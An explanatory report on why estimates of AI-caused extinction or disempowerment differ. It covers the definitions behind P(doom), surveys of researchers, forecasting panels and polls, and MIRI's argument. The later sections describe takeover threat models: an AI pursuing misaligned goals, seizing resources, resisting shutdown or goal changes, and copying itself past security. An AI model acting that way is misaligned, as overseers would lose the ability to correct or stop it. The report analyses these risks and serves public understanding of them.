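# Why people disagree about the probability that AI will disempower humanity, and how they justify their confidence

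## What the probabilities refer to

Many of the people who build and study artificial intelligence think it could end humanity's control over its own future, but they disagree widely about how likely that is. Their usual shorthand is P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad and irreversible outcome. The term began as slang on an internet forum, probably in 2009. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several eminent researchers began to warn about where the technology was heading. Individuals have since given figures from zero to above 99%.

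Two press reports from October 2026 show how widely views of the risk differ. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that he blames recent break-ins by AI agents on bad engineering. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, and that he has stopped saving for retirement.

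More careful wording would not reconcile those two, but it might reconcile other pairs. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) assured readers in September that AI would not wipe out humanity by 2030. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who said the same week that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans "within the next decade". Hubinger works at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers or users intend. A person could accept both statements by placing the danger in the 2030s, even though they seem to contradict each other.

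### Which outcome

People use "doom" for at least four things. The simplest is extinction, where no humans remain. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over the world, either because they seize it or because people hand it over. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes how people could hand over power without any conflict, as firms that let AI make decisions outcompete firms that keep slower human decision-makers in charge. Disempowerment means the permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive. Extinction is therefore one kind of disempowerment, and a lasting takeover that leaves everybody alive and comfortable is another. Lastly, people might use AI to ruin the future themselves, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship. Whether that counts as disempowerment is debatable, since some human would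 still be deciding.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies such a regime as an existential risk, along with extinction and permanent disempowerment. It reserves "catastrophic" for disasters that affect about a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery.

Other writers define these terms differently. *AI Survival Stories* (2026), a philosophy paper, defines P(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk", normally short for existential risk, to mean only extinction by AI. Growiec and Prettner note that P(doom) typically means extinction within this century, but they take their definition of existential risk from the philosopher Toby Ord, who includes any destruction of humanity's "long-term potential". If AI systems left people the solar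 system and kept the rest of the reachable universe, that would arguably be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, though many people would consider it a good outcome.

The choice of outcome also determines which objections matter. *Levels of Doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that although Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, frames his arguments around extinction, many of them would still apply if AI systems cared about humanity just enough to preserve it in some form. Showing only that AI would keep people alive would therefore rebut the case for extinction but not the case for disempowerment. The researcher Matthew Barnett gave different probabilities for different outcomes in a 2023 reply to the forum question *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*. He gave a single-digit probability that AI suddenly takes over the world and quickly kills everyone, and a higher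 one for extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods.

*Taboo P(doom)* points out that "the probability of doom" is also ambiguous because some people take it to mean the probability that disaster is already inevitable. Most people who give a figure mean only the probability that it will happen.

### By when, and on what condition

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of the probabilities that "p(doom)" can refer to. They include the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, and the probability that it does so within 80 to 200 years. Two others are the probability that everyone dies shortly after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the probability that everyone dies shortly after somebody builds superintelligence. AGI is AI about as capable as people in every area, and superintelligence is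 AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

Each of these has its own crux, a question whose answer would substantially change the estimate. The estimate for the nearest deadline depends a good deal on whether today's language models can lead to AGI. An estimate that assumes superintelligence depends instead on how hard alignment is. One reader of King's essay observed that someone who thinks language models are a dead end, and that real AGI would be hard to align, may give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

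Deadlines also change when people repeat estimates. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance by 2030. If the yearly danger stayed constant from September 2026, a 10% chance over ten years would come to a little over 4% by the end of 2030, so the restatement more than doubles the risk for those years.

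Conditions make a larger difference than dates. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true, and an unconditional one has to allow for the assumption being false:

P(doom) = P(superintelligence) × P(doom if superintelligence) + P(no superintelligence) × P(doom without it)

Growiec and Prettner report broad agreement that very advanced AI is the main contributor to P(doom), so the second product is usually small and a rough estimate can leave it out. Two people can then report the same P(doom) while disagreeing about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. If one person gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 90% chance of ending in disaster if it does, and another swaps the two numbers, both report a P(doom) of 9%. Signs that superintelligence was close would greatly raise the first person's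 estimate but barely change the second's, because the second person already expected it to arrive.

Soares and Yudkowsky's book title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. Soares's better-than-even odds of doom in the next ten years are unconditional, so he must also think it more likely than not that somebody builds superintelligence within the decade. A reader who accepted the book's whole argument but expected governments to ban the technology in time could consistently have a low P(doom).

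The outcome in that example depends on how people respond to the danger, and estimates also differ in whether they allow for such responses. An unconditional figure includes a guess about future laws, public alarm and the caution of companies. A figure that assumes no change of policy leaves those out and will normally be higher. Another of King's readers complained that people quote P(doom) as though it were a constant of nature, when human choices could greatly raise or lower it.

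### One person's several figures

On a podcast in April 2023, Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, spoke of something like "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level (Fortune, 2023). Listeners misread the numbers he had given, so that month he published a post, "My views on 'doom'", to distinguish between them. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* (Young, 2023) reproduces these estimates, which reflect his views at the time. In them, "powerful AI" means AI that can make human labour obsolete.

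| Outcome | Probability, April 2023 | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

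The rows overlap, since the 11% for deaths in a takeover is also part of the 22%. Only the last row, at 46%, comes near "50-50", and it includes the 20% in which most people die. In the remaining 26 points, more than half of what Christiano was counting as doom, most people are still alive ten years later. Anyone who took the podcast remark as a forecast of human extinction therefore more than doubled his figure. Even 20% is higher than his probability of extinction, because by "most" he meant more than half.

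The boundaries between the categories are vague. A reader of Young's page objected that a dictatorship propped up by AI might last a thousand years and then end, which would be neither a good future nor an irreversible loss. Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his day job, and he did not recommend that anyone defer even to that.

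### What the numbers can be checked against

Christiano's figures are credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. The usual test of a person's credences is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 10% if it rains on about one in ten of the days for which they give a 10% chance of rain. Testing calibration requires many forecasts.

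People can score forecasts of human extinction only if it doesn't happen, because otherwise nobody would be left to score them. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036, another gives 0.01%, and humanity survives. The first person gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.99%. Survival was therefore only about 1.1 times as likely on the second forecast (0.9999 / 0.9), which is very weak evidence in its favour. If the first person had said 95% instead of 10%, the factor would be about 20.

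Harford contrasts this with the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. To make expert predictions less vague, Tetlock tied each one to something measurable, set a deadline and waited. This works poorly for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the prediction. Tetlock has since joined a project in which AI forecasters also estimate the probability of smaller disasters caused by AI, starting at a billion pounds of damage or a thousand deaths. People can score those forecasts against what happens. How much they can learn about extinction from the scores depends on whether small and large disasters have the same causes.

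Odds are more useful than percentages for comparing very low probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 1% is 0.01 divided by 0.99, or 1 to 99, and 0.01% is 1 to 9,999. These estimates differ by less than one percentage point, but their odds differ by a factor of 101.

When a person gets new evidence, their new odds equal their old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Moving someone from 0.01% to 1% therefore takes evidence that is 101 times as likely if AI is going to cause the disaster as if it is not. Evidence of the same strength would move someone from 1% to just over 50%. A person who says 0.01% therefore needs reasons for reassurance about a hundred times as strong as those of a person who says 1%.

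### The argument that all sides discuss

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has split the basic argument for concern into premises and given each a probability. Several companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has a dependable way to give such a system the aims its makers intend. Greater intelligence need not bring better aims, on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle, cited by Growiec and Prettner, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Whatever the goal, having resources and staying switched on usually help. A capable enough system whose aims differed from ours would therefore have a reason to gain power and to stop people from taking it back, even if it was not conscious and bore nobody ill will.

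People who agree on the outcome, the date and the conditions can still disagree about this argument, although agreeing on those things is harder than it sounds. In a comment on Christiano's post, one reader put the chance of disaster above 95% if society failed to change course. Christiano replied that he put the probability of a takeover by systems that humans build at 15% with the efforts he expected, and at about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent one. The reader then explained that the 95% figure assumed instead that whatever measures people tried had proved insufficient. Christiano also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption.

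Christiano still thought the two numbers reflected a real disagreement. The reader thought it easier to build a transformative AI than to align one, and so expected disaster by default. Christiano had very little idea how serious the problem would turn out to be, and no argument had persuaded him that takeover was a strong default. Once the definitions are fixed, the main remaining disagreement is over whether AI much more capable than people would end up in control unless somebody made an exceptional effort to prevent it. People also disagree about how soon anyone will build such a system and whether the effort would come in time.

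## What experts, forecasters and the public say

The longest record of what AI researchers believe about these risks is a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace, who leads the series, ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, she said the 2024 results were coming soon. The latest published figures are therefore three years old, but they are still useful because Grace asked about much the same danger in several ways.

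### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2022 Grace wrote to authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, about 17%, replied. In October 2023 she wrote to around 20,000 authors at six conferences and journals and paid respondents about $50 each. This time 2,778 replied, a response rate she puts at 15%. The questions hardly changed between the two surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

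In 2023 every respondent received two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. One was about the long-run effect on humanity of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among five options, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", which the forecasting site Mantic (2024) reproduces. Grace randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the other question.

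| What respondents gave a probability for | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has an "extremely bad" long-run effect | 5% | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 10% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within the next 100 years | not asked | 5% |

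The figure in the third row should not be higher than the one in the second. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of those ways together. Different people answered each version, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but random groups from one population shouldn't differ in this direction. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to picture. Adding a 100-year deadline, which should lower the figure if anything, left the median at 5%.

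The doubling from 5% to 10% overstates the difference between respondents' answers. Many people answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from one to the next if only a few respondents change their answers. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the 2023 paper as reporting that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave a "greater than 10 percent chance". That must mean 10% or more, because otherwise the highest median would have been above 10%. So although one median is twice the other, the shares of people who answered 10% or more differ by only about ten percentage points. On the "extremely bad" question, the share was 38%.

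IFLScience also calls the 5% figures means, but they are medians. The means were higher, from 9% to 19.4% according to EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion*, because a minority of respondents gave very large probabilities. A journalist could truthfully report either that the typical researcher says 5% or that researchers say 19% on average.

Both numbers include outcomes other than extinction. Three of the four questions combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, and the fourth gave extinction only as an example. Grace accepts that we can't tell from the answers how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and she suspects that extinction's share is low.

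Critics of Grace's survey have focused on who replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because, he said, many of them adopted the viewpoint of people who already believe in existential risk. If many sceptics did the same, the medians would be too high. A 15% response rate and a median of 5% establish only that about 7% of the people Grace wrote to would give a figure of 5% or more.

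AI Impacts has some evidence that the true share is much larger. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of people who answered one question finished the survey. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, so AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced that figure. This is good evidence against the worry that alarmed people flocked to the survey, but weaker evidence against the worry that people like Dietterich stayed away. On the second worry, Grace has mainly an informal poll and twelve replies from people who declined the 2024 survey, two of whom gave objections of this kind.

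UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a larger survey that gave a very different impression. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what one thing worried them most about AI, and about 3% named existential risk. Because each person could give only one answer, the 3% measures priorities and is compatible with a median estimate of 5%. A researcher who gave AI a 10% chance of ending humanity might still name misinformation or job losses, which are already happening, as the biggest worry. The survey therefore doesn't support the title of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The response rate was also lower, at 4% according to AI Impacts.

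Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping work on frontier AI, the most capable systems. Their support for a slowdown doesn't show how likely they think disaster is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may think that far too high to accept, while another person who puts it at 20% may oppose a slowdown for fear that less careful developers would take the lead.

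### What the forecasting panel expects

More recent numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, set up in June 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. The panel's 339 experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys and wrote out their reasons (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts.

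Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median estimates under two assumptions about progress. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, the experts put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, they put it at 1%, 5% and 10%. Their estimates under faster progress are five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030.

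Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting first.

The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. Under rapid progress, their median was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the danger to AI. Under slow progress, the share attributed to AI was about 30%. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in everything, including war and disease, that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the older dangers were large enough on their own.

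The question counts only deaths, so an AI takeover that left nearly everybody alive would not count. All these figures are also conditional, so a reader who wants an overall probability has to decide how likely each kind of progress is. The panel had recently been moving towards expecting faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found in April and May that both experts and superforecasters expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier.

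The same survey also covered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about this event, despite their reputation for scepticism about AI risk. That reputation comes largely from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which they put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%.

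People can use the word "catastrophic" for harms that differ this much in scale. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reproduces estimates that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland collected from experts. Those experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 if the industry stays on its current path. The panel's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at no more than 1%, even with rapid progress. Most of that gap probably comes from the panel's definition of a catastrophe, which requires a tenth of humanity to die.

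### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his accusation that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Coxon did not give a probability in his statement. Within a day his colleague Evan Hubinger posted in support and gave an estimate of more than 10% within a decade, which made the headlines. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, but *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that he admitted the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

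Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Later that month, the nonprofit Palisade Research published video testimonies from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In one, Neel Nanda, a DeepMind research scientist, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters account carried by The Jerusalem Post, quotes him calling that figure "ridiculously high".

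Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports two higher estimates from the same weeks. Scribner gives a range of other estimates, some older.

| Person | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | P(doom) |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
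| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no deadline given |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | P(doom) |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of neural networks | 10–20% | P(doom) |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction |
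| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control, very soon |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | P(doom) |

The figures in the middle column are for different outcomes, deadlines and conditions, so they can't be used to rank how worried these people are. Williams's 70% is conditional, and the unconditional figure could be far lower. In 2023, Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. His new statement contains no comparable figure, and its new information is about timing.

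Most low estimates are in words rather than numbers. LeCun considers any figure a wild guess and instead compares the risk with that of nuclear war, which gives a number only if one knows how likely he thinks nuclear war is. Marcus also gave no number with his assurance about 2030. Averages of published P(doom) values therefore leave out many of the people who worry least. Hinton, whose own figure is in the table, shares LeCun's view of such numbers and told CNN that people who give them are "just making a wild guess".

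These statements also come from people who chose to speak. Palisade campaigns on AI risk and was looking for worried researchers, so its videos can't show how common the worry is inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is better evidence of that. This statement was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic. They warn of a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. The signatories didn't have to agree on a probability, which may be one reason so many could sign.

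### What the polls measure

Most opinion polls ask the public to choose from verbal descriptions of the risk, which produces results that look alarming. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought the same about AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. In a POLITICO/Public First poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026, the week after Hubinger's post, respondents chose from levels of risk instead. Of these, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

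Many people who chose "somewhat likely" in the YouGov poll probably meant that the danger is real and they wouldn't rule it out. If "likely" meant a probability above 50%, the result would imply that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity. But in 2026 the panel's median member of the public gave only a 35% chance that AI would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and anything that destroyed humanity would also kill 50 people. The samples were different, and both results could be literally true if many people expected AI to do little harm until 2050 and then to destroy everyone, but so many people seem unlikely to believe that.

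Experts' words are also hard to convert into probabilities. Ezra Karger, an economist who directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute, tells a story about Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When asked on a New York Times podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, Khan said she had to be an optimist, and then suggested about 15%. She sounded more reassuring than Nanda, who called 10% ridiculously high, but she gave the larger number.

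Saying that one is "concerned" is even further from giving a probability, because concern depends on both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. A parent can be very concerned about a one-in-a-thousand danger to a child. According to SmarterArticles, the Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026. That is good evidence of a change in mood, but Pew's question covers AI in general, including jobs and schoolwork. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) came closer to the subject in September and found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though "harm" can mean anything from a bad financial decision to extinction.

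Questions about policy have the same limitation. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64% said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. People can want this without thinking that humans are likely to lose control.

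SmarterArticles suspects that many people don't hold the stated belief very deeply. About 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that its organisers described as the largest protest yet about AI safety. Gallup's list of sixteen national worries in March 2026 did not include AI, but this is weak evidence because respondents can't select a worry that isn't on the list. The low turnout at the march is stronger evidence, although people who feel powerless also stay at home.

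### How the form of the answer changes the number

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger describes an experiment with several hundred members of the public his team recruited online. The team first asked them for the probabilities of several disasters by 2100. The median answer was 2% for human extinction caused by AI and 5% for human extinction from any cause. The 2% fell between the answers of the superforecasters and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, and Karger's first thought was that his team could have saved itself trouble by asking random people on the internet.

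The team then went back to the same people and showed them the true probabilities of eight or ten rare events, such as death by lightning (about 1 in 300,000). According to AI Impacts, respondents now gave their answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a fall by a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

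A follow-up casts doubt on the idea that the low numbers are people's real estimates and that they say "2%" when they mean "almost never". When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. Those respondents apparently meant that AI-caused extinction was as unlikely as anything they had been shown, so the list determined their number. Karger could not tell whether they were badly calibrated or just wanted to signal that the risk was very low. The experiment also changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which mattered more.

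Comparisons with known events can also improve an estimate, sometimes by raising it. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Her guess could be checked against death records, but no similar data exist for checking whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is closer to the true chance of extinction.

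The result also casts doubt on the surveys of AI researchers, who gave percentages without seeing any examples of rare events. Grace replies in the FAQ that someone who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Yet 5% is the median that Karger's respondents first gave for extinction from any cause, before they lowered it to 1 in 15 million. Her other replies are stronger. Many researchers gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. Those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers than the rest, but their answers should have been lower if reflection exposed this kind of mistake. She also points out that only one study has found so large an effect. As of September 2024, when the interview came out, Karger's team had not tried the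 experiment on experts or superforecasters.

### Which differences survive

Comparisons between groups are most reliable when both groups answered the same question in the same form, because any distortions then affect both. By this standard, AI experts give extinction a higher probability than superforecasters do. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' estimate was about eight times as high. That ratio could shrink or grow if both groups first saw a list of rare events, but the order would reverse only if the list affected the experts much more strongly. In the 2026 panel, both groups think AI will probably cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, so they disagree about how often such a disaster would lead to the end of humanity.

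The finding about rapid progress is reliable for a similar reason. The same experts answered for both scenarios, so even if all their probabilities are too high or too low, they clearly think the speed of progress is one of the main things that determine the risk.

No comparable evidence shows whether the public is more or less frightened than the experts, and the results vary enough that a writer could choose one to suit an argument. The public looks far more frightened in the YouGov poll. In Karger's first set of questions it falls between experts and superforecasters, and in his second it looks almost unconcerned. It is more optimistic than both groups about the smaller disaster.

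The median estimate among machine-learning authors means little, since a change of wording doubled it. A more reliable finding is that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction or permanent disempowerment, however Grace worded the question. So more than a fringe of the field takes the danger seriously, unless the people who ignored the survey think very differently from those who answered it.

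Differences in wording cannot explain how much individuals disagree. Hubinger puts the probability that every human dies by 2036 at more than 10%. The panel's median expert, even assuming rapid progress, puts the probability that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050 at 5%. Hubinger's estimate is more than twice as high, for a much worse outcome and a deadline fourteen years earlier.

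## The case for near-certain catastrophe

The best-known case for an estimate far above Hubinger's comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares now leads. In *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) claims that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, but it attaches no percentage to this central claim.

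People who expect catastrophe are not always equally sure of it. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reports that Yudkowsky told a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, called the situation "extremely dire, but not hopeless" in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023), and added that he wouldn't be working on the problem if he were totally confident of failure. In an exchange in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Yudkowsky objects to people trading P(doom) figures. He wants them to argue about the underlying factual questions and add these up into a guess only at the very end.

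### From greater ability to extinction

MIRI expects AI to pass human ability quickly instead of settling near it. In about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a capable AI could help design its own successor. Bensinger thinks any one of several such advantages could be enough to take AI well past human ability.

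The institute also expects such an AI to pursue goals, meaning only that it would keep acting to bring about a particular long-term result. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about chess, but if an opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another and keeps playing to win. Long projects need the same persistence because plans often go wrong, so a company that trains an AI to finish them also trains it to get around obstacles. Those obstacles could include people who try to switch the AI off or change its goal.

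MIRI is pessimistic mainly because of the goals it expects an AI to have. Engineers create a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the AI's behaviour scores well. They don't write its goals in directly, and nobody can read the resulting goals off the numbers. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants. People ended up wanting things that had gone along with reproductive success, such as sweet and fatty food, rather than reproductive success itself. Those tastes were a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. MIRI expects training to give AI systems goals that are similarly imperfect substitutes for what their developers wanted.

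For most goals an AI might have, the best plan would not involve keeping people alive. People use land, water and sunlight that an AI could put to other purposes, and they might build a rival AI. Even an AI that people could not threaten might cover the Earth with machinery whose waste heat made the planet uninhabitable. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about us at all, "we tend to die as a side effect".

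Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check what it had produced and devise new tests. MIRI answers that developers' corrections change how an AI behaves under observation but not what it is aiming for, just as a tiger can learn not to eat its trainer without wanting the trainer to live. That may be true of today's methods, but the comparison with evolution can't show it, because nobody was making corrections during evolution.

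### Predicting the end but not the path

MIRI's leaders don't claim to be good at forecasting in general. Their book separates "hard calls", such as when superintelligence will arrive, from "easy calls". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two examples of easy calls from the book's introduction. Anyone can predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will come up. Anyone can also predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can work out where each molecule will be ten minutes later. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), MIRI's leaders consider it an easy call that people would by default lose control of superhuman AI.

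They use chess as an example with an intelligent opponent. A beginner can predict that Stockfish will win but not which moves it will make, since anyone who could predict its moves would play as well as it does. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks people to imagine the world as a larger chessboard on which machines will one day make better moves than we do.

MIRI makes a confident forecast despite many unknowns by treating survival, rather than extinction, as the outcome that requires many things to go right. A detailed story is normally improbable because any of its steps can fail. Bensinger quotes Jack Rabuck, an observer who had listened to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interview Yudkowsky for four hours. Rabuck observed that Patel seemed to think extinction required a long series of steps, so that preventing any one of them would save humanity, while Yudkowsky thought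 survival required the long series. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into many steps. He thinks ruling out one method of takeover achieves little, because a superintelligence could prepare several and would need only one to work.

The rules of chess guarantee that the two players want incompatible results, so the chess analogy supports a prediction about who would win a conflict but not about whether there would be one. To show that a conflict would happen, MIRI has to rely on its argument about goals, which nobody has tested nearly as thoroughly as Stockfish's strength at chess. MIRI replies that conflict doesn't require hostility, only a stronger party with a better use for the same resources. Some optimists hope that an AI would still gain by trading with people, since even a party that is better at everything can profit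 from trade with a weaker one. MIRI points out that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and that horses then depended on how much people cared about them. But horses still exist because some people are fond of them. An AI that cared slightly about humanity might keep some people alive too, which would avoid extinction but not disempowerment.

Chess players also start with equal forces, and *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that AlphaZero, a chess program DeepMind revealed in 2017, was superhuman only in such evenly matched games. A good human player with enough extra pieces can beat a program that would win every even game. People would have a similar advantage at the start of a conflict with AI, because they would control the factories, power stations and armies. Kraus adds that better security could stop an AI from copying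 itself or reaching a biology lab, that simpler AI systems could monitor it, and that inventing new weapons might take a long time.

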